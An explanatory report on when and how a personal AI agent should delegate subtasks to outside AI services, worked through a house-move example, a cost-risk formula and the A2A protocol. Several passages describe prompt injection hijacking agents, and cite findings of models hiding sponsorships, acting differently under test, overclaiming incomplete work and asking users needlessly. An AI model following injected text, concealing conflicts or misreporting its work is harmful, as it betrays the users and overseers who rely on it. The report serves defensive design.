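# How a personal AI agent can safely hand work to outside AI services it cannot inspect

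## What the personal agent hands over and what it cannot see

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one user and has access to some of that user's data, accounts or money. It carries out tasks, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds the information for an email, writes it and sends it. The agent often passes part of a task to an outside service, meaning an AI model or agent that another party runs and whose workings the personal agent cannot inspect.

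Delegation means handing over a subtask together with the data and authority needed to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes it from merely splitting a job into parts. Whoever delegates also passes on authority and responsibility, and so has to settle who answers for the outcome.

Consumer personal agents are new and growing fast. One of them, Instinct, has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer. The company behind it, founded about a year earlier, announced on 28 September 2026 that it had raised 1 billion dollars at a valuation of 10 billion. By then users were spending money through the agent at a rate of more than 1 billion dollars a year, about half of it on travel, according to 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview with the founder on a Chinese business site. The company tells users in Instinct's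 *Privacy Policy* (2026) that completing their tasks "may include engaging third parties on your behalf".

### A house move

Suppose a user is moving to a flat in another city and asks a personal agent to have the new lease reviewed before signing, compare removal firms, and pay a 900 euro deposit to the firm the user picks. The agent can read the user's mailbox and documents and can pay from one account. It finds an outside service for each task. A legal-technology startup reviews leases, a comparison site ranks removal firms, and a booking service collects the firms' deposits.

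Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that matter when someone delegates it. The parts of the house move differ in three of these: how much private background the work requires, how hard the result is to check, and whether anyone can undo it.

| Subtask | What the service has to receive | Checking the result | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease review | The whole lease, with names, addresses, rent and bank details | Partial: the agent can look up each clause that the review quotes, but a clause the review missed leaves no trace | The user can ignore a bad review until signing; nobody can recall the copy of the lease |
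| Comparison of removal firms | Two postcodes, a date and a rough volume of furniture | Good: the firms can confirm their prices, and a second service can repeat the comparison | Easy until the user books |
| Deposit | The booking details and authority to move 900 euros | Good for the amount and the payee; whether the van arrives is known only on the day | Difficult once the money has left the account |

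Tomašev and colleagues argue that work needing little background can go to less trusted parties, while work with irreversible effects calls for stricter controls. The house move shows that a subtask can be low-risk in one respect and high-risk in another. Paying the deposit is easy to check but hard to undo. The lease review requires no authority over money, yet it exposes more of the user's private life than the other two subtasks combined. The comparison determines where the deposit goes, even though it looks harmless on its own.

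A service may also receive more information than it needs, because the personal agent writes the message. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in a simulated world of businesses, landlords and friends, using situations designed to tempt them to share a private detail with people who didn't need it. Three foundation models with only basic instructions kept the detail private in 62%, 82% and 74% of runs. Fo, an assistant made by the researchers' own company, Wajo, did so in 91% of runs, or 79% with its guardrails off. Even with the guardrails on, Fo wrote a relative's diagnosis or the user's phone number into its drafts, though a separate check usually removed the detail before delivery. Fo also tried to email people the user had never approved, including a moving company that a building manager had asked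 it to contact, but the guardrail held these messages back while Fo asked the user. The results are good evidence that agents over-share, but because Wajo had an interest in a wide gap between Fo and the plain models, and no real person or business took part, they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### The parties to a delegation

The user usually deals only with the personal agent, but the company that makes the agent has its own suppliers. Instinct, for example, uses outside providers of AI models. It also trains its own models on user data unless the user opts out, although it exempts data from a linked Google Workspace account.

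In human agency law, one person acts for another, and a longer chain is a series of such pairs. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, contrasts this with an AI agent, whose behaviour several parties shape at once. A trainer produces the model, a host serves it, a developer adds instructions and tools, and the makers of those tools supply part of what it reads. The user can neither observe nor change most of this. The outside service has a similar group of companies behind it, so when a personal agent delegates, it connects one group to another.

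An outside service may pass some or all of its work to further services, forming a delegation chain. The lease-review startup may own no model and send each lease to whichever model is cheapest that day through a router, an intermediary that forwards requests to AI models and can read and alter what passes through it. The startup may also hire a translation service for a clause in another language. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings travel down such chains, because each agent carries out any request that breaks no firm rule without questioning whether it still fits the original purpose. If the user wants to know whether the lease permits subletting and the startup passes on only "summarise this contract", the last model in the chain can write a perfect summary that doesn't answer the user's question.

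A personal agent can also divide work among subagents, which it starts and directs itself. The company that makes the agent chooses a subagent's model, writes its instructions, can log its steps and can stop it. The company can do none of this with an outside service. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, therefore suggest nested boundaries of trust, with separate regimes for subagents, for other agents under the user's control and for unknown external agents. Tomašev and colleagues list four options: the agent does the task alone, gives it to a subagent whose capabilities are "fully known", uses an outside agent that has already earned trust, or tries one it has never worked with. "Fully known" is an overstatement, since nobody can predict everything a language model will do, but the maker of a subagent at least knows which model it uses.

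An ordinary software tool, such as a currency converter, performs one fixed operation on inputs of a fixed form, and anyone can reproduce its errors. An outside AI service accepts a goal in plain language, decides how to pursue it, and may answer the same request differently on another day. It also returns free text, which the personal agent has to interpret.

Much of this traffic uses one of two open standards. A2A (the Agent2Agent protocol) lets one agent find another, send it a task and receive the result. MCP (the Model Context Protocol) lets an agent use tools and data sources. An agent cannot tell from the standard alone what is at the other end, because a "tool" on an MCP server may be a database lookup or another company's language model.

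In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) points out that software engineers' usual protection is poorly suited to this situation. Inside one product, a developer can attach a condition to every database query so that it returns only this user's emails, and nothing the agent reads can remove the condition. The right boundary between two people's agents is harder to write down. Hylak would let a roommate's agent find out whether dish soap is already on order, which requires access to the order history, but not ask for the most embarrassing purchase in it. Hylak expects protection to move from fixed rules to the models, perhaps with many separate safety classifiers and certainly with a better grasp of social convention. Wajo's experiment lends some support to separate checks, since private details leaked in 9% of runs with them and 21% without. Hylak also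 sees an advantage in delegation, because a therapy agent that knows a great deal about a user but cannot send email may be safer than one agent with access to every account.

### The information gap

Economists call this situation the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent who may have different motives and who knows things the principal does not. The terms are awkward here because the personal agent is both the user's agent and the outside service's principal.

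The personal agent cannot see which model the service uses, how that model was trained, or what instructions its operator has added. These hidden qualities exist before any work begins. The lease-review startup might advertise a leading model and answer with a cheaper one, which is called model substitution. Its model might have been trained on many American leases but few from the user's country. Its operator might have instructed the model to keep reviews short, or to end them by recommending the startup's paid legal advice. The review that the personal agent receives can be fluent and still get the tenancy law wrong.

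Once the service has the lease, it can take hidden actions. It may process all of the pages or only the first few, and since computation costs money, a company that charges a flat fee earns more when it does less. It may also delete the document, keep it or forward it. The reply reveals little about any of this. For example, under the terms in Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, if a user sends ChatGPT a request through an Apple device without signing in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not store the request unless the law requires it, and must not train models on it. If the user has signed in, OpenAI may log the same request and train on it. The answers could be identical in both cases, so the user could not tell from them which rule applied. A contract between the two companies protects the user in the first case, but the user cannot observe whether either company keeps it.

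The hidden interests belong mostly to the companies. Tomašev and colleagues write that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, though they cite laboratory experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected a test. They expect the nature of the problem to change once agents act for many people and firms, with objectives unknown to one another. Cheong and colleagues compare AI providers to an estate agent who steers clients towards the property with the higher commission. A provider might favour its commercial partners, collect conversations to train competing models, or quietly give less computing power to customers who pay less. Cheong and colleagues also cite a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues, in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Some promoted payday loans when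 the operator instructed them to. The models could do all this without lying, through omission and selective emphasis.

A commission can matter even when it is disclosed. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, told the interviewer that advertising would lead an agent to manipulate its users, and that Instinct will stay free for users and take a share of transactions from merchants instead. This avoids the conflict of interest that advertising creates, but the company will still earn more when its agent buys from merchants that pay it. The company also has an interest in lock-in. The same interview puts retention at 80% among users who have linked their core assets to Instinct and describes trust as the company's main defence against competitors. Retention could be that high because users are satisfied or because leaving is too much trouble.

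Human brokers and lawyers owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot currently fulfil this duty. The personal agent therefore has to work without it.

### Four kinds of service

Suppose the comparison of removal firms leaves out the cheapest one. An honest but low-quality service may have overlooked it. A self-interested service may have left it out because the firm pays no commission. A hostile service may have invented the whole list, and a hijacked one may have followed an instruction that a rival firm planted on its own website. The user loses money in every case and cannot tell from the list alone what went wrong. The cause matters because a safeguard that works against one kind of service can be useless against another.

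Even when a service is honest and competent, the agent must confirm that it is dealing with that service and not an impostor. It should also send only the data the task requires, since thieves break into honest companies too. Heavier checks mostly add overhead here, which is a reason to match them to the stakes.

An honest service may still do poor work, but the agent can measure quality. It can consult the service's reputation (the public record of how it has behaved towards past clients), set trial questions with known answers, and check the finished work. Attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about the software running on a remote machine, will not reveal poor quality, because an honest service is running exactly the software its operator claims.

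A self-interested service can still pass a trial. A comparison site, for example, may quote every price correctly but put the firms that pay it at the top. The agent is better protected if it asks a second service with a different source of income, withholds data the company could profit from, and keeps records that would support a complaint. Attestation also has some value, because a self-interested company may swap in a cheaper model to save money.

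Reputation protects least against hostile and hijacked services. A fraudster can write favourable reviews under many false identities, which is called a Sybil attack, and a hijacked service earned its good record before the hijacking. The agent can verify who runs the service, but its main protection is to limit what a bad service could do. It can do this with a scoped token, a digital permission limited to stated actions, amounts and times. If the token permits only a single payment of 900 euros to one named firm today, a thief can do little with it. The agent also needs to treat the service's reply as untrusted.

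Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI reads that makes it follow someone other than its user. Cheong and colleagues attribute this weakness to how language models work. An agent has no cryptographic way to verify who its legitimate user is. It processes a user's command and a paragraph from a stranger's document as input to the same reasoning process, and its training rewards it for responding to instructions in that input. Developers now train models to rank instructions by source, but failures persist. In one case that Cheong and colleagues cite, outsiders could edit a document that set the rules for a group of agents. Agents that read the instructions planted there went on to attack other agents, remove users and send unauthorised emails. If a personal agent handling a house move sends the lease to an outside review service, text hidden in the lease could hijack the service,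 and text in the service's reply could hijack the personal agent, which has access to the user's mailbox and money.

### Consumer products in late 2026

Several mass-market assistants already pass requests to outside companies, and they differ a good deal in what they tell the user.

Siri, Apple's assistant, has been able to consult ChatGPT since December 2024, but only if the user enables the extension. If Apple's software estimates that ChatGPT might have a useful answer, Siri asks whether to send the request. Apple says the request goes with any attachments, the time zone, country, device type and language, the feature in use, and an approximate location in place of the IP address. The confirmation rules now depend on the version. According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, which covers iOS 27, people who use the new Siri AI, still in beta, have to ask for ChatGPT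 explicitly and cannot turn confirmation off, though everyone else can. On iOS 26, a request that begins "Ask ChatGPT" also goes through without confirmation, but Siri still asks before it sends photos or files.

So many questions may discourage use. According to court documents described in MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI was disappointed with the results of the integration, and the multistep opt-in was a source of friction. The documents come from a lawsuit with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, so they are not neutral evidence. Apple nevertheless seems to be preparing for more outside models. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reports that a developer found a mechanism named "Model Delegation" in the iOS 27 code that would let Anthropic's Claude appear in Siri as ChatGPT does. As of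 mid-September, Apple had not opened these interfaces to the public, according to Nicolas's *Siri-Unterbau* (2026).

Amazon has taken a different approach with its assistant Alexa+. *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025) announced a kit for connecting other firms' specialised agents, and Amazon adopted MCP in July 2026. In an example from Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), a customer mentions a broken washing machine and Alexa+ may suggest finding a repairer on Thumbtack, a marketplace for tradespeople. Taskrabbit, Priceline and others planned to let customers complete tasks and pay through Amazon Wallet, using the payment method saved in their Amazon account. These ways for outside firms to connect were still in preview at the time of the announcement.

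Customers can browse a store of Alexa+ add-ons and enable the ones they want. Amazon's *Build for Alexa+* tells developers that Alexa also brings services up "proactively based on customer context and intent", and the customer doesn't need to know the service's name. Booking, payment and confirmation all happen in the same conversation, with "no handoffs". This is convenient, but it makes the boundary between Amazon and the other company easy to miss. Siri's question at least shows users when their data is about to go to another company.

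ChatGPT can act as the personal agent and call apps from other companies. Before a user connects an app, ChatGPT shows what types of data the other company may receive and displays that company's privacy policy, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third party devs*. OpenAI forbids apps from requesting full chat transcripts. Its developer guidelines also require the user's confirmation for any action that sends data outside ChatGPT or changes an external system.

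Users can choose when ChatGPT asks for permission to use an app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always ask" setting, under which ChatGPT checks with the user even before it reads information from an app. A second setting lets it read freely but ask before making changes, and a third approves low-risk actions automatically. Some apps and accounts also offer "Allow all actions", which OpenAI describes as carrying elevated risk and leaves out of the standard account-wide settings. For asset trades and similar transactions, OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says the user must explicitly confirm each one in a separate step that the financial provider controls, whatever permission the user has saved for the app. There is no such extra step for data. Once an app has received it, VentureBeat notes, the outside developer is responsible for how the app handles it.

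## Deciding whether to delegate a subtask

The A2A and MCP protocols let a personal agent reach an outside service, but neither specifies when it should. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, conclude that the two protocols help systems work together but do not establish trustworthy delegation. The agent has to decide whether to delegate before it looks for a service, because searching takes effort and some subtasks should not be delegated at all.

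### Properties of the task

The framework that Tomašev and colleagues published in February 2026 starts with eleven characteristics of the task. Five of them matter most when the service is unfamiliar. The other six are complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, required resources and constraints.

| Property | What the agent has to ask | Oversight that Tomašev and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
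| Verifiability | How hard and costly is it to check the result? | Automatic checks if the result is easy to test; otherwise a highly trusted service or expensive supervision |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the effects? | Explicit confirmation before an irreversible step; after a failure, stop or call a human instead of retrying |
| Criticality | How bad would a failure be? | Permission that lasts only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate |
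| Private context | How much sensitive background does the work need? | Privacy terms agreed before the work starts; a less trusted service is acceptable if it needs little background |
| Subjectivity | Is success a matter of taste? | The user states preferences and gives feedback along the way; a pass-or-fail contract is enough for objective tasks |

Under what Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition" in their framework, an agent delegates a task only if it can check the outcome precisely. Otherwise, it splits the task into smaller parts until it can check each one with an available method. "Review this lease" fails that test, but "quote every clause that mentions subletting" comes closer, because the agent can look up each quotation in the lease. Even after splitting the task, though, it is still hard to check whether the service missed any clauses.

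The framework also sets a "complexity floor", below which an agent should do tasks itself. These are short, predictable, unimportant tasks that don't justify the overhead of negotiating, agreeing terms and checking the work.

Tomašev and colleagues propose this framework but report no experiments. *AESP* (2026), which sets out an economic protocol for AI agents, describes their work as a "conceptual treatment" that leaves implementation open. The framework also doesn't specify how to weigh one factor against another, so an agent can't use it to decide what to do with a task that is easy to check but impossible to undo, like the deposit in the house move.

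### A simple decision rule

One way to weigh these properties against each other is to express them in money. The agent should delegate when

(1 − p)V − c − k − p(1 − d)L > W

where

- V is the value of a good answer,
- c is the price of the service,
- k is the cost of checking the answer,
- p is the chance that the service is hostile, or that someone has hijacked it,
- d is the chance that a check stops the harm in time,
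- L is the loss if nothing stops it, and
- W is the net value of doing the work without outside help.

Suppose a good answer is worth 50 euros and the agent's own attempt is worth 30. The service charges 2 euros and checking costs 3. One service in fifty is hostile (p = 0.02), and a check stops half of the attacks (d = 0.5). If a successful attack costs 2,000 euros, delegation is worth 49 − 2 − 3 − 20 = 24 euros. That is less than the agent's own attempt is worth, so the agent should keep the task. If the agent can cap the loss at 200 euros, for example with a scoped token, the last term falls from 20 to 2. Delegation is then worth 42 euros, so the agent should delegate.

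Solving the rule for p gives the highest risk worth taking:

p = (V − c − k − W) / (V + (1 − d)L)

With a potential loss of 2,000 euros, the highest acceptable chance of failure is 15/1,050, or about 1.4%. With a potential loss of 200 euros, it is 15/150, or 10%. The agent's trust threshold, meaning the confidence it needs in the service, is therefore 98.6% in the first case and 90% in the second. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish a service's public reputation from the threshold each delegator sets for each task, so a service with an excellent record may still fall short for a dangerous task. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) formally defines an agent's authority so that the required probability that an action is permissible never falls as the action becomes more severe.

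The numerator, 15 euros, is the most the risk can cost before delegating stops being worthwhile. If the agent's own model improves until its attempt is worth 45 euros, the numerator falls to zero, and even a service with a very small chance of being hostile isn't worth using.

The rule assumes that every service that isn't hostile gives a good answer, which is optimistic. If one in five of those answers is worthless, the average V falls from 50 to 40. Delegating in the capped example then yields 32 euros instead of 42, which is still better than not delegating, but only narrowly.

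Averages are also a poor guide to ruinous losses. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 100,000 euros lowers the expected gain by only 10 euros, yet few users would want their agent to take that risk to get a cheaper removal van. An agent therefore needs some fixed limits that no expected gain can override. Zhu and Cai propose a similar idea, "justified delegation", which means expanding what an agent may do only where there is evidence that it can detect failures and recover from them safely. They call this a heuristic, not an observed law.

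### Leaked data and the trouble with p

For leaked data, d is zero because a check examines what comes back, and the harm happens when the data goes out. A thief running a lease-review service would have good reason to return an excellent review, which the agent would approve while the thief kept the bank details. In the worked example, setting d to zero reduces the value of delegation from 24 euros to 4 euros with the larger loss. With the loss capped at 200 euros, the value is still 40 euros. Better checking cannot prevent a leak, so the agent has to send less data.

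Other attacks leave evidence that a check could find. Tomašev and colleagues list hostile services that return subtly corrupted data, hide a weakness in the finished work to exploit later, or manipulate the AI that checks the result. Using a single value of d for all of these attacks is a simplification, and d may be lower than it appears if the checker is itself a language model.

The chance of hostility, p, is the hardest number to estimate. Hostile services are presumably rare and hide what they do, and victims of a data leak may never learn which company caused it. Even after n successful independent jobs, the failure rate could be as high as about 3/n (a standard rule of thumb, at 95% confidence). An agent would therefore need about 30 jobs without an incident to show that p is below 10%, and roughly 210 to show that it is below 1.4%. The calculation also assumes that the service will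 treat the next client like the earlier ones, which a patient fraudster would not do. An agent can learn something about p from past conduct, but reducing L will often be easier.

The agent also can't rely solely on asking an outside service whether it can do the subtask. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that reports its confidence to a user and may misreport it for its own benefit. In some of the model's equilibria, the user decides whether to delegate based on the report, while in others the user ignores the report and either always delegates or never does.

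*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, finds that overestimating the AI's reliability leads to too much delegation and more damage to quality. Underestimating it leads to more manual work and smaller gains. Because p is this uncertain, an agent should apply the rule twice, once with a likely value and once with a pessimistic one. If both give the same answer, the agent doesn't need a more exact figure.

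### The alternatives to a stranger

W stands for the best alternative, so the agent has to consider several.

The obvious alternative to an outside service is the agent's own model. It usually runs in a supplier's data centre and already processes the user's mail, so using it to review a lease involves no new party. The work still needs checking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with six models and 1,200 runs. In half of the runs, the agent had to use its own subagents. This increased the share of the material that the agent read, but when a review was incomplete, the agent's account of it was still misleading.

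A model on the user's device protects privacy best. *HARISSA* (2026) points out that a purely local system shares no data with third parties, but that laptops and phones can run only small models, which tend to fail on questions that need specialised knowledge or several steps of reasoning. *HARISSA* draws on earlier findings that a model's internal state after reading a question predicts whether its answer will be correct. An agent could use such a signal to estimate W before it considers outside help.

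Delegating to a known supplier is riskier than keeping the subtask on the user's device, but less risky than giving it to an unknown service. The agent can judge the supplier by past dealings, and a contract may cover sensitive data. *HARISSA* gives the example of the business associate agreement, a contract for health data in the United States. The data still leaves the user's control, but the user knows whom to hold responsible.

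Both p and k are highest for an unfamiliar service, because the agent has to investigate the service as well as check its work. The service's answer therefore has to be much better than the alternatives to justify using it. Tomašev and colleagues add that for high-consequence tasks, a human may require fewer resources than an AI that has to be monitored. For the lease, that human could be someone at a tenants' association.

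The agent can also ask the user, who may decide, do the work or drop it.

### Whether outside specialists are worth the risk

A service can be useful even if it doesn't share the user's interests. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that a rational person would let an agent decide everything only if it were almost perfectly aligned with them. But delegating a single kind of task can make sense despite a considerable conflict of interest, if the agent knows more or has better options.

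Herrmann and colleagues use boxes to illustrate when to delegate. Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and earns 2 on average by always opening it. Bob knows one value the box does not contain, but his payoff differs from Alice's by +4 or −3. Alice does slightly better without Bob, because the conflict of interest outweighs his extra knowledge. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can also open two other boxes, which contain only gains. Alice should then delegate, even if Bob charges a modest fee. Herrmann and colleagues call this advantage "reach". A comparison site has reach if removal firms give it prices that they don't publish.

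The main argument for keeping work in-house is that the quality gap between models anyone can download and the best closed models has become small. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under 2,500 dollars could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for benchmarks. According to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best downloadable ("open-weight") models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, a gap it compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of these open-weight models are too large for a home computer.

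Local models can already answer most everyday questions. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), the best local model answered 88.9% of a set of chat queries correctly, but only 64.9% of a set that required more reasoning. Agent work is harder still. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with a small local model, Qwen3.5-9B, in existing personal agents and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. When they also adapted the prompts, tools and settings to local models, the systems came within 3.2 points of the best cloud model on average and equalled or beat it on four of eight benchmarks. The adaptation relied on a cloud model that read records of the local system's work, so private data leaves the device at that stage if those records come from the user's real tasks.

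*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for outside help. The study gave each of eleven models from seven companies the option of passing subtasks to the others. By its most optimistic estimate, success rates would have been 15 to 31 points higher if every task had gone to the model with the best record in the skill it required. Weak models had the most to gain. MiniMax-M2.5 could have gone from 17% to 80% on a set of general research tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, already at 93%, had almost no room to improve.

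Little of this benefit appeared in practice. The models chose the best candidate in only 7.5% to 29.5% of delegations, depending on how they received information about the others, and average quality hardly changed. One reason is that they seldom delegated. Another may be bias, since GPT-5.5 chose models from its own company 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, although that figure comes from only 52 delegations. The models chose best when they could look up a factual profile of each candidate during the task. This suggests that an agent should check a service's record when it needs the service, rather than rely on what it already associates with the name.

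These experiments compared general-purpose models. None of the eleven models in *DecisionBench* was hostile, so p was effectively zero, and no commercial specialist such as a lease-review company took part. For an agent that already runs on a leading model, the results give little reason to pay an outside service for better general reasoning. Reach is a stronger reason to delegate, because a better model would not give the agent unpublished prices or the right to practise law. Users with small or local models have more to gain from outside help, but they also give up more of the privacy that made a local model attractive.

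Herrmann and colleagues note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. An agent can try out ten comparison sites, but it can't safely send a user's lease to ten unfamiliar services to see which one misuses it.

### When to ask the user

The user knows how much a leak would hurt, how much a better answer is worth, and what the original instruction was meant to cover, but rarely knows more than the agent about whether a service is honest. *Toward a Science of Intent* suggests that an agent act alone within the actions its principal has approved, ask at the boundary, and escalate or do nothing beyond it. A result close to W under the decision rule is such a boundary, so the agent should ask the user.

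Every question uses up some of the user's attention. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. In Wajo's test of its own assistant, Fo, the assistant avoided violations in 94% of the runs that contained a trap, against 59% to 75% for the plain models, but the simulated user had to answer 0.82 questions per run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50. In matched runs where the user would always have said yes, Olieslagers and colleagues still counted 0.42 questions per run for Fo and 0.06 to 0.19 for the plain models. Fo also failed to go ahead slightly more often. One unnecessary question is a small burden before a 900 euro payment, but for a price comparison the burden may outweigh the risk it removes.

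Developers can't leave the decision to delegate to a model's judgement. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios in which an assistant could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. All ten asked less often when they had to carry out a task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two settings differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't reveal the cause, but it does show that an agent that is cautious when judging actions may not be cautious when carrying out tasks.

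The models also differed in how strongly they responded to irreversibility and higher stakes. When an action became irreversible, the share of cases in which they went ahead fell by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Higher stakes reduced that share by 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough because some scenarios changed more than one thing at a time.

Written rules worked far better. When a policy stated exactly when to ask, the three models Pochampally tested this way made the right decision in 97.3% to 100% of cases, and all errors were unnecessary questions. An estimate of p is less clear-cut than those policies, so it makes sense to do the arithmetic in ordinary software and give the model a plain instruction, such as "ask before paying any new payee more than 100 euros".

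The phrasing of the agent's question also affects whether it acts on the user's answer. After a simple request for permission, a plain "yes" led the models to act in 97.5% of cases. When the request also asked for information, the figure fell to 75%. A good question can be answered with yes or no and names the service, the data or money involved, and the worst that could happen.

### The rule applied to the house move

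The euro amounts below are invented to show the method. For the lease and the deposit, p is 2%. For the comparison it is 5%, because fraudulent removal firms have a motive to influence a ranking.

| Subtask | V | c + k | d | L | Value of delegating | W | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease review, complete lease | 150 | 15 | 0 | 3,000 | 72 | 100 | Keep |
| Lease review, no names or bank details | 150 | 15 | 0 | 300 | 126 | 100 | Delegate |
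| Comparison of removal firms | 60 | 5 | 0.8 | 1,100 | 41 | 25 | Delegate |
| Deposit, open access to the account | 40 | 6 | 0.5 | 6,000 | −27 | 35 | Keep |
| Deposit, capped at 900 | 40 | 6 | 0.5 | 900 | 24 | 35 | Keep |

Whether the agent should delegate the lease review depends on what it would send. The risk of identity theft from sending the complete document outweighs the benefit of a better review. If the agent removes names and bank details first, the specialist is worth using, but only while it is clearly better than the agent's own model. If the agent's own review were worth 130 euros instead of 100, the agent shouldn't send even the redacted lease. The user should also have a say, since only the user knows whether the lease contains something more sensitive than bank details.

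The comparison is the easiest subtask to delegate because it exposes little and its result is simple to check. The loss in the table includes the 900 euro deposit as well as 200 euros of overpayment, because a rigged ranking could lead the user to a fraudulent firm. Even so, delegating is better by a wide margin, and the agent doesn't need to interrupt the user until it is time to choose a firm.

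The agent should pay the deposit directly to the removal firm. It can make the bank transfer itself, and a booking service would add a fee and another party that could take the money. The risk that the van never arrives is the same either way, so it doesn't affect this choice. If the firm accepts bookings only through the service, W falls to roughly zero and delegation with the 900 euro cap becomes worthwhile. In that case, the agent should ask the user before delegating, because the user agreed to pay the removal firm and has never heard of the booking service.

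## Finding a service and checking who runs it

If the agent decides to send the redacted lease to a specialist, it has to find one and check that the address belongs to the company it means to use. A2A helps the agent find a service but does much less to establish who runs it.

### An A2A exchange from start to finish

In A2A, the personal agent is the client and the outside service is the remote agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four kinds of object: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact (a finished result).

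An agent card is a machine-readable file that lists a service's name, skills, address and login requirements. The service publishes it under a fixed file name on its own web domain, so an agent that knows the domain can fetch the card directly. The agent can also get the card from a registry, or the agent's developer can supply it in advance. The basic card is public, but a service may keep a fuller version for clients that have logged in.

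The agent then chooses an interface from the card, which lists one or more in the service's order of preference, each with an address, a message format and a protocol version. The agent takes the first one it can use and has to state its own protocol version with every request. Ghumare warns that a service treats a missing version label as the old version 0.3, so an up-to-date agent that omits the label can get an error from a service that supports only 1.0.

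The card also lists the authentication methods the service accepts, such as an API key (a secret string that identifies the client) or OAuth 2.0, the system behind most "log in with" buttons. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agent obtains its credentials outside A2A and attaches them to each request. The specification recommends, but does not require, that the agent check the server's TLS certificate, which browsers use to confirm they have reached the right domain.

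The agent can now send a message containing text, files or structured data. For the house move, this might be a question about subletting with the redacted lease attached. The service may answer a simple request immediately. For longer work, it opens a task, which has its own identifier and moves through a fixed set of states.

| State | Meaning | What the personal agent should do |
|---|---|---|
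| Submitted or working | The service has received the task or is processing it | Wait, up to a deadline |
| Input required | The service wants more information | Decide afresh whether to disclose it |
| Authorisation required | The service wants a credential or an approval | Treat this as a request, since the state itself grants nothing |
| Completed | The service considers the task finished | Fetch the artifact and check it |
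| Failed, cancelled or rejected | The task has ended without being completed | Start a new task or use an alternative |

The agent can track the task by checking its state at intervals, keeping a connection open for updates, or giving the service a web address to notify. It can also ask the service to cancel, though the specification doesn't guarantee that cancellation will succeed. The agent should be especially careful with the "input required" state, because a service could use it to ask for information the agent withheld. For example, a lease-review service could ask for the bank details that the agent removed, and an agent trying to finish the task might supply them.

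A2A is designed for opaque remote agents, so the client sees only the card, the task's state and whatever the service returns. This lets competing companies work together without revealing how their systems operate. But the service itself reports when a task is "completed", and it can do so without breaking the protocol even if it skipped most of the lease or forwarded it to another company. The card's main fields don't cover the price, the model behind the service or how long it keeps a client's data, so the agent has to look for these elsewhere.

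The service may also lack information about who is asking. The data company Eon moved three specialist agents in its internal assistant onto A2A. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Eon's Rachel Neriya Schifter reports that the protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Eon would still choose A2A. Leaving out the user's identity is an advantage for a lease review, because the service doesn't need it. But for a booking, the agent has to add the name itself, and the service has no standard way to confirm that the agent acts for that person.

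### Backing and measured use

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open software projects, that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August. Version 1.0, the first stable version, was released on 12 March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also hosts MCP. In November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*).

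The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced that more than 150 organisations supported the standard, but an organisation can support it without running a service that strangers can use. For *The A2A Standard* (2026), API Evangelist, a research site on software interfaces, looked for agent cards on every host it could reach in its catalogue. It found that 65 of 22,341 organisations, about 0.3%, published one. A client following the specification could read only ten of the 65 cards.

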